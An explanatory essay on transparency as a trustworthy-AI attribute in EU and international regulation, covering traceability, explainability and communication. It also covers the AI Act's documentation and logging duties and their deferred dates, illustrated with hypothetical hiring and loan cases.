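# Transparency as an attribute of trustworthy AI: traceability, explainability and communication in regulation

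## Where the transparency requirement comes from

In AI regulation, transparency means that the people who need information about an AI system can get it in a form they can use. For a hiring system, an inspector needs to know how the company trained and tested it, a recruiter needs to know how far to rely on its scores, and a rejected applicant needs to know the reason for the rejection. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which covers the European Union's main AI law, gives a practical reason for the requirement. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to judge whether, for instance, a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

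Regulators list transparency among the trustworthiness attributes, the properties that a system needs in order to deserve trust. Trust is an attitude that people have, while trustworthiness is a property of the system or the organisation behind it, and either can exist without the other. Recruiters may trust a CV-ranking tool with a polished screen even though it ranks people badly, and a careful, well-tested tool may sit unused because the staff dislike it. Regulation aims at trustworthiness. Transparency is a slightly odd attribute on the list because publishing a system's error rate can easily lower people's trust in it, though trust should fall if the error rate is bad.

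### The 2019 Guidelines

The European division of transparency into traceability, explainability and communication goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the Commission set up in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group's work from the perspective of its coordinator. Governments and private bodies were already publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI, and firms operating in the EU had no good way of knowing which ones to follow. The Commission asked 52 experts, including lawyers, engineers, philosophers and representatives of industry and civil society, for one European framework that practitioners could use. They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019.

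The Guidelines derive seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. One of the requirements is transparency, which covers traceability, explainability and communication. The other six are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

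Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from documents and logs, how a developer made a system and how the system produced a given output. Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for what the system did. The explanation should suit whoever receives it, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. Communication means telling people that AI is in use, what it can and cannot do, and what rights they have. An organisation can manage one of these and fail at the others. For example, an employer might keep perfect logs but tell applicants nothing.

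Smuha describes the Guidelines as voluntary and reports that the expert group worried companies would sign up to them as a public relations exercise. In response, the group wrote a list of concrete questions for developers and deployers, which became a self-assessment checklist in July 2020 after a trial period. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force opposed the term "trustworthy AI" in their response to the draft, *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019). The experts kept the word "trustworthy", which now appears throughout European law.

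### From guideline to recital

Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Those rules are the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The expert group's work remains in the Act's preamble, where numbered recitals give the legislators' reasons for the articles that follow.

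Recital 27 lists the seven requirements again and paraphrases each one. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* page defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", while making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons of their rights. This definition omits the word "communication" but keeps all of its content.

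Recital 27 differs from the Guidelines in a few details. The legislators call the expert group's requirements "non-binding ethical principles". The word "appropriate" leaves room to argue about how much traceability or explanation a given system needs. In the Commission's summary of the Guidelines, the humans who interact with a system must be told about its capabilities and limitations, whereas in Recital 27 that information goes to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Members of the public are told that they are dealing with AI, and affected persons are told their rights. Under this wording, a job applicant has no particular claim to know how often the software misjudges applicants.

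The usual rule, stated in the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. An applicant therefore cannot win a case on Recital 27 alone and must rely on an article. If the article's wording is unclear, she can cite Recital 27 to argue for the reading that gives her more information. Under the recital, the seven principles can also serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, and standards bodies can take them into account.

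### Models, systems and the people around them

A party's duties under the articles depend on its role. Suppose a company trains a large language model that can draft, translate, summarise and write code. A software firm builds a recruitment tool on that model and sells it under its own brand. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to rank job applicants, one of whom is rejected.

The language model is a general-purpose AI model, able to perform a wide range of tasks and to be built into many different products. It is not yet an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. To turn the model into the tool, the software firm has to add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything else) telling it to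 score each CV against the job description, a screen where the recruiter sees the ranking, and perhaps a rule that drops every candidate below a certain score. The Commission's page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, which is subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Using the same model in a recipe app would not be classed as high-risk.

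Article 3 of the Act defines the main roles, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* page reproduces the definitions in their July 2026 version. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company that trained the model and the software firm are both providers, each of its own product. The software firm is also a downstream provider because it builds on a model. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists a separate annex of the Act for the information that model providers must give such firms. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of business.

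The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom a deployer makes a decision with the help of an AI system. She has no contract with either provider and may never see the tool. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old loan applicant in the same position, whom a bank turns down because her account balance is too low. They note that Article 86 of the Act gives her a right to a clear and meaningful explanation under certain circumstances.

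Each of these businesses knows only part of why the applicant was rejected. The model's provider knows about the training data and the tests but may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring. The software firm wrote the prompt and chose the cut-off score but did not train the model. Only the supermarket chain knows whether a recruiter looked at the ranking critically or just accepted it. A full explanation therefore needs information from all of them, which is a large part of why the Act spreads its transparency duties over several articles.

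The chain can also become a provider itself. If it drops the specialist tool and has a general chat assistant rank the CVs, it gives that assistant a high-risk purpose, and under Article 25 it can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which would leave the chain with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to meet them.

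### The articles and their dates

The table matches the three components to the main articles and puts general-purpose models in a separate row. The dates are for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

| Component | Main articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 11 (technical documentation), 12 (record-keeping) | 2 December 2027 |
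| Explainability | 13 (information for deployers), 14 (human oversight) | 2 December 2027 |
| | 86 (right to an explanation) | 2 August 2026 |
| Communication | 13 (information for deployers), 26 (duties of deployers) | 2 December 2027 |
| | 50 (telling people about AI and marking its output) | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 53 (documentation by model providers) | 2 August 2025 |

Article 13 appears twice because the information it requires has two uses. It should help deployers interpret a particular output and tell them what the system can and cannot do. The *Recital 72* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu justifies both uses on the grounds that some systems are opaque and complex, and that deployers cannot fulfil their own duties without understanding the system.

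Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page shows that the Act as first adopted had a general start date of 2 August 2026, with the chapter on general-purpose models starting a year earlier and the rules for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The legislators said the technical standards and national authorities were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them, now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to high-risk systems under the product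 legislation in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

Besides moving dates, the amendment will let small and mid-sized companies supply their technical documentation on a simplified form. Where one company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office alone now supervises that system, with some exceptions. A tool like the one in the example, which comes from a separate software firm, generally stays with national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the legislators did not change the obligations for general-purpose models or, with one exception, the transparency obligations that start on 2 August 2026.

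Those duties, set out in Article 50, took effect on schedule, as Fadilpašić (2026) reminded companies that day in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. The exception was that providers of generative systems already on the market before that date had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial.

In December 2026, the provider of the model underlying the supermarket's recruitment tool already has documentation duties under Article 53. If the tool includes a chatbot that interviews the applicant, Article 50 requires that she be told she is talking to a machine. If it only ranks CVs in the background, Article 50 does little for her. The duties to document the tool, log its operation and instruct the recruiter are still a year away, as is the supermarket chain's duty as deployer, under Article 26, to tell her that it is using such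 a system. Data protection law separately gives her some rights.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is outside the deferred sections, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The amending regulation does not resolve this. A cautious employer would prepare to give explanations now, though there is a decent argument for waiting.

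Some tools will remain outside the rules after December 2027. Under Article 111 as amended, a high-risk system that is on the market before the start date is exempt from everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions until the system's design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a city council could not rely on an old hiring tool indefinitely, as a supermarket might. For software built on general-purpose models, a lot will depend on what counts as a significant change. Model providers release new versions every few months, and a software firm that switches to a new one may change how its tool ranks people without changing its own code. The amendment has no specific rule for that case.

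## How transparency differs from the other attributes of trustworthy AI

Transparency is the most popular principle in AI ethics, but guidelines use the word to mean different things. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) checked seven documents, including the 2019 Guidelines and the AI Act, against 24 criteria, such as whether a document calls for information about training data. It found that no two documents had fully compatible ideas of transparency.

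### Five definitions

The main American text is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its definitions are in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC put transparency and explainability under separate headings in their vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Their draft *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) repeats the vocabulary's definition of transparency.

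The engineering association IEEE has a transparency standard, IEEE 7001, for autonomous systems from care robots to chatbots. Winfield and colleagues described it shortly before its adoption. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers transparency in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of a recommendation that its Council last revised in May 2024.

| Text | What transparency is | Where explainability belongs |
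|---|---|---|
| EU | Traceability, explainability and communication | Inside transparency |
| NIST | The extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to people interacting with it | Separate, paired with interpretability |
| ISO/IEC | Communication of appropriate information about a system to the relevant stakeholders | Separate |
| IEEE 7001 | Transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that means something to the recipient | Inside transparency, as the part that non-experts can access |
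| OECD | Meaningful information that helps people understand AI systems, know when they are dealing with one and challenge the results | In the same principle |

IEEE's definition is the strictest, since it requires the information to be honest and to bear on the causes of what the system did. Under the looser ISO/IEC draft, an explanation can express either a rationale, meaning causes that affected the decision, or a justification, meaning grounds that would be enough for the decision whether or not they affected it. Suppose the supermarket's tool marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in her CV, and she also lacks a forklift licence that the job requires. Telling her about the licence could count as an explanation under the draft, but it would not meet IEEE's definition, because the missing licence did not affect her score.

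IEEE 7001 also includes a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, on which assessors grade a system separately for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A care robot might score well for users because it can answer "why did you do that?" in plain language, but badly for accident investigators because it records nothing. An average of the two grades would be of no use to either group.

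ISO/IEC's definition depends heavily on the words "appropriate" and "relevant". *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, November 2025) helps to clarify them by listing things a company might disclose. The final draft groups these by social and environmental context, system, model and dataset, and they range from labour practices to uses that the provider rules out. The OECD (2024) is more cautious about explanation, asking for plain information on the data, factors and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The provider of a large neural network could argue that providing this information is seldom feasible.

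### What, how and why

NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct, though it expects each to support the others. Transparency lets people see what happened in the system, explainability lets them see how the system reached its decision, and interpretability lets them see why it did so and what the result means to the user.

For the rejected applicant, the "what" might be that the tool gave her CV 41 points and a rule dropped everyone below 50. The "how" might be that the model compares each CV with the job description and gives recent experience a lot of weight. The "why" might be that her last warehouse job ended four years ago. It would also include what the score means: her CV is a weak match for the job description, which is little evidence of how well she would work.

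In practice, the "how" and the "why" are hard to separate. NIST suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most people would call explaining the prediction. Under the EU's division, both questions belong to explainability, which is part of transparency.

The difference between these definitions matters when somebody promises transparency. Suppose a software firm gives the supermarket complete records and test results but does not know why any particular candidate got her score. Under NIST's definitions, the firm could call its tool transparent and admit to a separate problem with explainability. Under the 2019 Guidelines, the tool would lack one of the three parts of transparency. A contract between an American provider and a European deployer should therefore state which definition it uses.

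"Interpretability" has the least consistent meaning of the three words. Broadly, it means how well a person can understand a model or its output. NIST uses it for the meaning of the output. In the ISO/IEC draft, a model has "intrinsic interpretability" if people can follow its decision criteria from its own structure, which they usually cannot do when the model has millions of parameters. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, also associate the word with simple models. They add that computer scientists often use "transparency" for this property of an algorithm, while lawyers use it for something much wider, involving developers, users and society.

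Even the people who write the definitions revise them. In an October 2021 draft, before the framework came out, NIST (2021) presented all three terms as matters of how people perceive a system, and transparency meant that the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST is now revising the framework again, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) had to add a footnote to *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* after publication because they had presented a definition of interpretability as one of explainability.

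### Telling transparency apart from the other attributes

The same chapter by Kieser and colleagues describes a hypothetical system that predicts which students will fail a physics exam. In a test on 1,000 students, 50 of whom fail, 93% of its predictions are right, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 95% of the time. The system catches only 30 of the 50 failing students, and 50 of the 80 students it flags pass. If the provider published all these figures, along with the training data and the design, the tool would be fully documented but still poor at finding students who need help. Publication would still be useful, because a school that saw the full results could decline to buy a tool it might well have bought on the 93% figure alone.

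A credit-scoring tool that a company runs on its own servers and that returns only a score may be very accurate. The lender can partly measure this by waiting to see which borrowers default, but it cannot find out how the applicants it rejected would have done. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is.

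Robustness, the ability to keep performing under varied conditions, is also separate from transparency. If a provider states in its manual that its CV tool misreads two-column layouts, the recruiter knows to check those CVs by hand, but the tool still misreads them. A competitor might disclose nothing about how its tool works, yet that tool could read every layout correctly.

A transparent rule can still be unfair. An employer might publish a scoring rule that deducts points for every year out of work, which penalises parents who stayed at home with their children. A secret rule, on the other hand, might treat everyone fairly. The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit assessments were neither transparent nor fair. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts how the authority relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration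 background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Access would have made the unfairness much easier to prove, but it would not have made the algorithm fair.

Accountability, unlike transparency, requires someone to answer for the result. Suppose a city publishes the formula it uses to rank families for social housing, so that anyone can work out their score. The contractor that wrote the formula has closed, the housing office insists that it only applies the numbers, and no official has the power to correct a mistake. The rule is transparent, but nobody is accountable for its results. In Busuioc and colleagues' account, transparency is a first step that makes oversight possible. Someone then has to question the information,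 and those responsible have to face possible consequences if their justifications fall short. If none of this happens, they attribute the problem to weak accountability rather than a failure of transparency.

Accountability is harder to achieve without transparency, and NIST holds that accountability presupposes it. A company could offer a limited form of accountability by promising to compensate anyone its opaque tool harms, unconditionally. But it still could not justify any particular decision, and victims would first have to discover that an error had occurred.

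Auditability is easily confused with transparency because both depend on good records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. A firm might keep flawless records and show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but tell the public nothing. Another firm might publish long descriptions of its system without keeping the logs an auditor would need to confirm them. The 2019 Guidelines place auditability under accountability.

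Human oversight requires someone with the power to intervene. A recruiter who can overrule every ranking has that power, but lacks the information to use it well if the system shows only a number. A rostering system, by contrast, might display clear reasons for each shift it assigns even though no manager can change the roster.

A transparent system can still violate privacy. A dating app might announce that it reads private messages to train its matching model, which would be transparent but also a serious intrusion. An app that runs entirely on the user's phone and deletes everything afterwards protects privacy well, but nobody can later reconstruct what it did.

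### Separating the three components

A system can also have one of traceability, explainability and communication without the others. A bank could log every input, output and model version of a neural network that scores loan applications. An investigator could then rerun any application and get the same score, but still have no reason to give the applicant. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, describes a similar problem with driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders. Accident investigators could tell from the recorded data what went wrong but not why.

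Another bank might use a scorecard with five questions and keep it in a locked drawer. The scorecard is explainable because anyone who saw it would understand it in a minute, so the bank could easily give reasons for its decisions. However, the bank lacks communication because it tells applicants nothing, and it lacks traceability because it throws the completed cards away.

People might call both banks' models black boxes, but the ISO/IEC draft distinguishes two kinds. A "closed box" shows outsiders only its outputs. An "opaque box" lacks intrinsic interpretability, so people cannot follow its workings even with full access. The scorecard is a closed box that people could understand if the bank disclosed it. A neural network with published parameters is open to inspection but still opaque, so it needs some kind of explanation method.

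Finally, a shop might tell customers only that its chatbot is an AI, in a notice at the start of each conversation. This is only the first part of communication, though IEEE 7001 treats such identification as the starting point of transparency for the general public. A customer cannot learn from the notice what the chatbot is bad at, why it refused her a refund, or whether the shop kept a record of the conversation.

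### Whether transparency is only a means

Most of these authors value transparency as an enabling attribute, one that does little good alone but lets people check the others. NIST's diagram of trustworthy AI shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. Busuioc and colleagues call the value of transparency instrumental and say that it follows rights. If a law gives people a new right, they may need new information to use it.

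If information matters only for its uses, information that nobody can use is worthless, however much of it a company discloses. Edwards and Veale, as reported by Gyevnar and colleagues, warn about the "illusion of a legal right" to explanation. Under it, companies might get away with poor automated decisions as long as everyone receives some explanation, even one that doesn't help them challenge the outcome. The argument can also weaken the applicant's claim to information, because if an inspector has already checked the hiring tool thoroughly, it is less obvious why she needs to see anything herself.

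The reply is that people are owed some information for its own sake. Gyevnar and colleagues come close to this view when they take up Jongepier and Keymolen's argument that people often have a legal or moral right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. This right does not depend on whether a machine was involved. If an employer owed applicants a reason when a human recruiter read their CVs, it still owes them one after replacing the recruiter with software.

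To test whether such a right is separate from usefulness, suppose the job is gone, no appeal is possible, and the applicant is about to retire and will never apply for anything again. A true account of why she was rejected would have no practical use. Many people would still feel that the supermarket wrongs her by refusing to give one, and that it would be worse to let her believe a person had read her application when nobody had.

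That intuition seems right, but it justifies only some kinds of transparency. It supports giving people the reasons for decisions about themselves and telling them when they are dealing with a machine. It is hard to see how anyone could be owed the labelling protocol of a training dataset for its own sake, so the case for technical documentation of that kind has to rest entirely on the enabling argument.

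### The objection that trust means not checking

AlgorithmWatch objected to the term "trustworthy AI" and, as part of that objection, argued against putting transparency at the centre. It reasoned that trusting someone partly means being willing to rely on them without being able, or even needing, to check what they do, so people who trust an AI system will rarely be curious about it. It concluded that transparency has a complementary role in a trust-based society. AlgorithmWatch also asked whether people are supposed to trust the software or the humans behind it, and whether their trust should carry over when a developer retrains the system.

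The best reply starts from the difference between trust and trustworthiness. The ISO/IEC draft defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", which does not require every stakeholder to do the verifying. Airline passengers can reasonably rely on a plane they have not inspected because engineers certify aircraft and investigators read the flight recorder after a crash. Winfield and colleagues hold up this system as a model for AI. The few people who check on everyone else's behalf need the information to do so.

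This reply is a partial concession because it moves some of the passengers' trust from the aircraft to the investigators. It also works only where such investigators exist and have access. AlgorithmWatch has a fair point about the vocabulary too, since it is unclear what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" once someone has verified the system. But the objection gives no reason to drop transparency. Someone who relies on a hiring tool that nobody has been able to examine is trusting it in AlgorithmWatch's sense, and may be wrong to do so.

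### Secrets, and who may see them

There are good reasons to withhold some information. A note to the ISO/IEC definition of transparency says that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. NIST also asks organisations to consider the need to safeguard proprietary information. It adds that analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it.

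Privacy conflicts mainly with traceability. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the draft Guidelines called for developers to keep track of all the data they feed to a system and to document its decisions, which may expose the people those decisions are about. For example, a complete log of a hiring tool contains every applicant's CV and scores. The company can limit access so that an applicant sees only her own entry, an inspector sees every entry and the public sees only totals. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to store the log and somebody may steal it.

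The usual security objection to transparency is that people will game a system once they know how it works. AlgorithmWatch mentioned this objection and added that gaming can be unfair to people who understand the algorithm less well. How serious the problem is depends on what the system measures. If applicants learn that a hiring tool gives points for forklift licences, some will get one, which should benefit the employer. If they learn that it gives points for the word "motivated", applicants will add it to their CVs and the score will become useless, though it was probably a poor measure already. Secrecy makes more sense in fraud detection, where even a well-chosen signal may stop working once fraudsters know about it.

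Trade secrets are the most contested issue. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, from a logic of communication, in which the company describes what it keeps hidden. They think the debate about AI has shifted from disclosure to communication, so that a company can offer explanations instead of documents and no outsider can check whether the explanations are accurate. They were writing in 2022 about the proposal for the AI Act, which they considered to be mainly about secrecy, so their criticism does not automatically apply to the final law. The general point still holds, because an applicant who gets a clear and friendly explanation of her score is no better off if it is false and nobody can find out.

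One proposed compromise is to disclose sensitive material only to trusted expert bodies. A regulator or accredited auditor would see the code, training data and logs under a duty of confidentiality, and the public would learn whether the system passed. The AI Act already contains a version of this. Verma and colleagues explain that for certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, a "notified body" examines the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates. IEEE 7001 takes a similar approach. At its higher levels, certifiers may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests, while bystanders get warnings and information about data collection.

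Under the compromise, competitors and fraudsters learn nothing, only a few people see personal data, and those people can read the code, which most members of the public cannot. But Busuioc and colleagues warn that giving visibility only to specific audiences, under confidentiality rules, risks placing whole areas beyond oversight, and that such rules can obstruct courts and parliaments, among other bodies. The public also cannot tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one. According to Verma and colleagues, AI auditors still lack standard tools and metrics and often have to work from incomplete documentation. Outsiders do not find companies' internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results, and a confidential external audit would have the same weakness.

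Restricted disclosure therefore makes most sense for source code, model parameters and raw data, which few people could use properly and some would abuse. The expert body should at least publish what it examined, which tests it ran and which of them the system failed. Even then, its certificate could not replace the reasons owed to an affected person. The supermarket's applicant might learn from it that the tool works well on the whole, but she would still not know why it rejected her.

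## Traceability through documentation and logs

Traceability applies both to an AI system as a whole and to each of its outputs. Tracing the system means being able to find out where the training data came from, how people labelled it, which design choices the developers made, what tests they ran and which versions they released. Tracing an output means being able to find out what information the system received, which version of the model processed it, under what settings, and what a person then did with the result. Companies mostly keep the history of the system in documents and the history of each output in logs, which are records that software writes automatically as it runs.

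An investigator usually needs both logs and documentation. She might learn from a log that version 4.2 of a model scored a loan application, and from the documentation that the developers trained that version on applications from a single region. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, lists records that connect the two, such as a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run. With these, she can trace a bad output back to the model and then to its data.

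The European standards body CEN defines traceability generally in *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging, as the ability to trace an AI system and its history from specification to retirement. For the Act's article on logs, the draft narrows this to reconstructing enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A credit-scoring system could pass this check even if it had rejected an applicant by mistake.

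### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk AI system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) summarises as the intended purpose, design specifications, data sources, testing methods and risk management processes. The documentation should also cover labelling and data cleaning, because Article 10 regulates both and the provider must show that it complied.

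The simplified form for smaller companies is open to firms with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to the trade association ACT's guide *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). Notified bodies must accept the form. Such a company can sell a tool that scores millions of people, so a system that affects many people may have only a short file.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the current wording.

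The article requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system, which is more than the law requires. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, must decide for itself which events are relevant.

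The Act also sets how long companies must keep these records and who may see them.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system enters the market or service | National authorities, and the notified body if one assesses the system |
| Logs | Provider and deployer, as far as each controls them | 6 months | Whoever holds them, and national authorities on a reasoned request |
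| Instructions for use | Deployer receives them; any importer keeps a copy | 10 years for the importer's copy | Deployer and national authorities |

The ten-year period starts at the system's release, not its last use, so a bank still using a 2028 system in 2039 may find that the provider has discarded the file. The six-month period for logs is a default that other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change. Providers that are financial institutions must keep their logs with the documentation they hold under financial services law.

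Deployers do not receive the technical documentation, but their instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities that obtain documents or logs must treat them as confidential. None of these provisions gives an affected person access to the documentation or logs. She can complain to a regulator, which may request the records, or she can use data protection law to request the personal data in them.

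### Standards for logging

The Act leaves most of the detail to voluntary technical standards. Providers have an incentive to follow them because, once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, which under Article 17 includes procedures for record-keeping. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it takes legal effect on 14 October. Two other standards cover logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither was final. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage, while the European one, prEN 18229-1,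 had just gone out to national members for comment. According to Smith, the international text supplies the technical specification and the European text ties it to the Act.

CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its edition of the international one on 14 June 2027. Providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems would then have about six months before their logging duties begin in December 2027. The first edition may also contain known faults. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can, as an exceptional measure, skip the formal vote after a positive round of comments and deal with the comments in the next version.

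CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the November 2025 draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, and a user's request and its outcome. Automated monitoring might detect an attack, unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual change in how well the model fits the data it receives). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that entries should contain error codes, retry attempts, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Most of this would help an engineer diagnose a fault. It would be less useful to someone investigating a refused loan, because the software may have run perfectly and only the entries for the request and its outcome would matter.

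The European draft links logging requirements to possible harm. Where a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log. The international draft gives a good reason for this: developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Records may therefore be least complete for the people a system judges in its first months.

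### A refused loan, eight months later

Suppose a bank builds its own credit-scoring system on a language model rented from a supplier. On 3 March 2028 the system recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The applicant complains on 3 November. The six-month minimum retention period had ended two months earlier, so many companies could lawfully have deleted the log. The draft standard's longer period might not have helped her either, since a refused loan is probably not an irreversible harm. This bank still has the log because it keeps it with its financial records.

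| Field | Entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | L-20817, 3 March 2028, 10:42 | Which decision this is |
| Input as the system received it | Income €2,400 a month; two missed payments in 2026 | What data the system used about her |
| Model version and training-run identifier | Supplier's January 2028 model; bank's scoring software 4.2, run 311 | Which system scored her, and which documentation applies |
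| Settings | Instructions no. 17; random seed 5521; cut-off 600 | Which rules were in force |
| Retrieved documents | Full text of the lending policy of 1 March 2028 | What the system looked up |
| Output | Score 580, "refuse" | What the system recommended |
| Human action | Officer 114 opened the file at 10:50:05 and confirmed at 10:50:45 | Who approved the refusal, and when |

The investigator can settle several points in an afternoon. The model was the one the bank had tested and documented. Officer 114 approved the refusal 40 seconds after opening the file, which left little time to read it. The applicant's payslips show an income of €2,900 a month, so the system scored her on the wrong figure.

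The investigator cannot learn from the log why two missed payments counted as heavily as they did, which is a question of explainability. To find out whether the system generally scores part-time workers too low, she would need thousands of entries rather than one, and preferably the repayment records of the people who got loans.

She can at least test whether the wrong income mattered by running the application again with €2,900. If the score rises above 600, the bank probably refused the loan because of the mistake. But the test is valid only with the model, settings and documents from March 2028, and the bank may no longer have them all.

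Article 12 does not list any of the table's fields for credit scoring. A bank could argue that a much shorter log, with versions, running times and errors, covers the events relevant to the article's purposes. If an authority accepted that argument, an investigator could confirm from the log that the system was working normally on 3 March, but would learn very little about the applicant.

### Why reconstruction fails

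A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the investigator runs the unchanged application 100 times, she might get a score below 600 in 60 runs and above it in the other 40. A bank that stored only the input could not prove which score it got in March, so it has to store the output too. It can also record the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, or set the software to always pick the most likely word. Even then, a rented model may not give exactly the same output again, because the supplier's computers process requests in batches and tiny rounding differences depend on the batch.

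An applicant who was refused a loan but would have got it in 40 runs out of 100 was partly unlucky, and the bank would have a hard time defending the refusal. The bank's log contains only one run, so nobody would discover the variation without rerunning the system.
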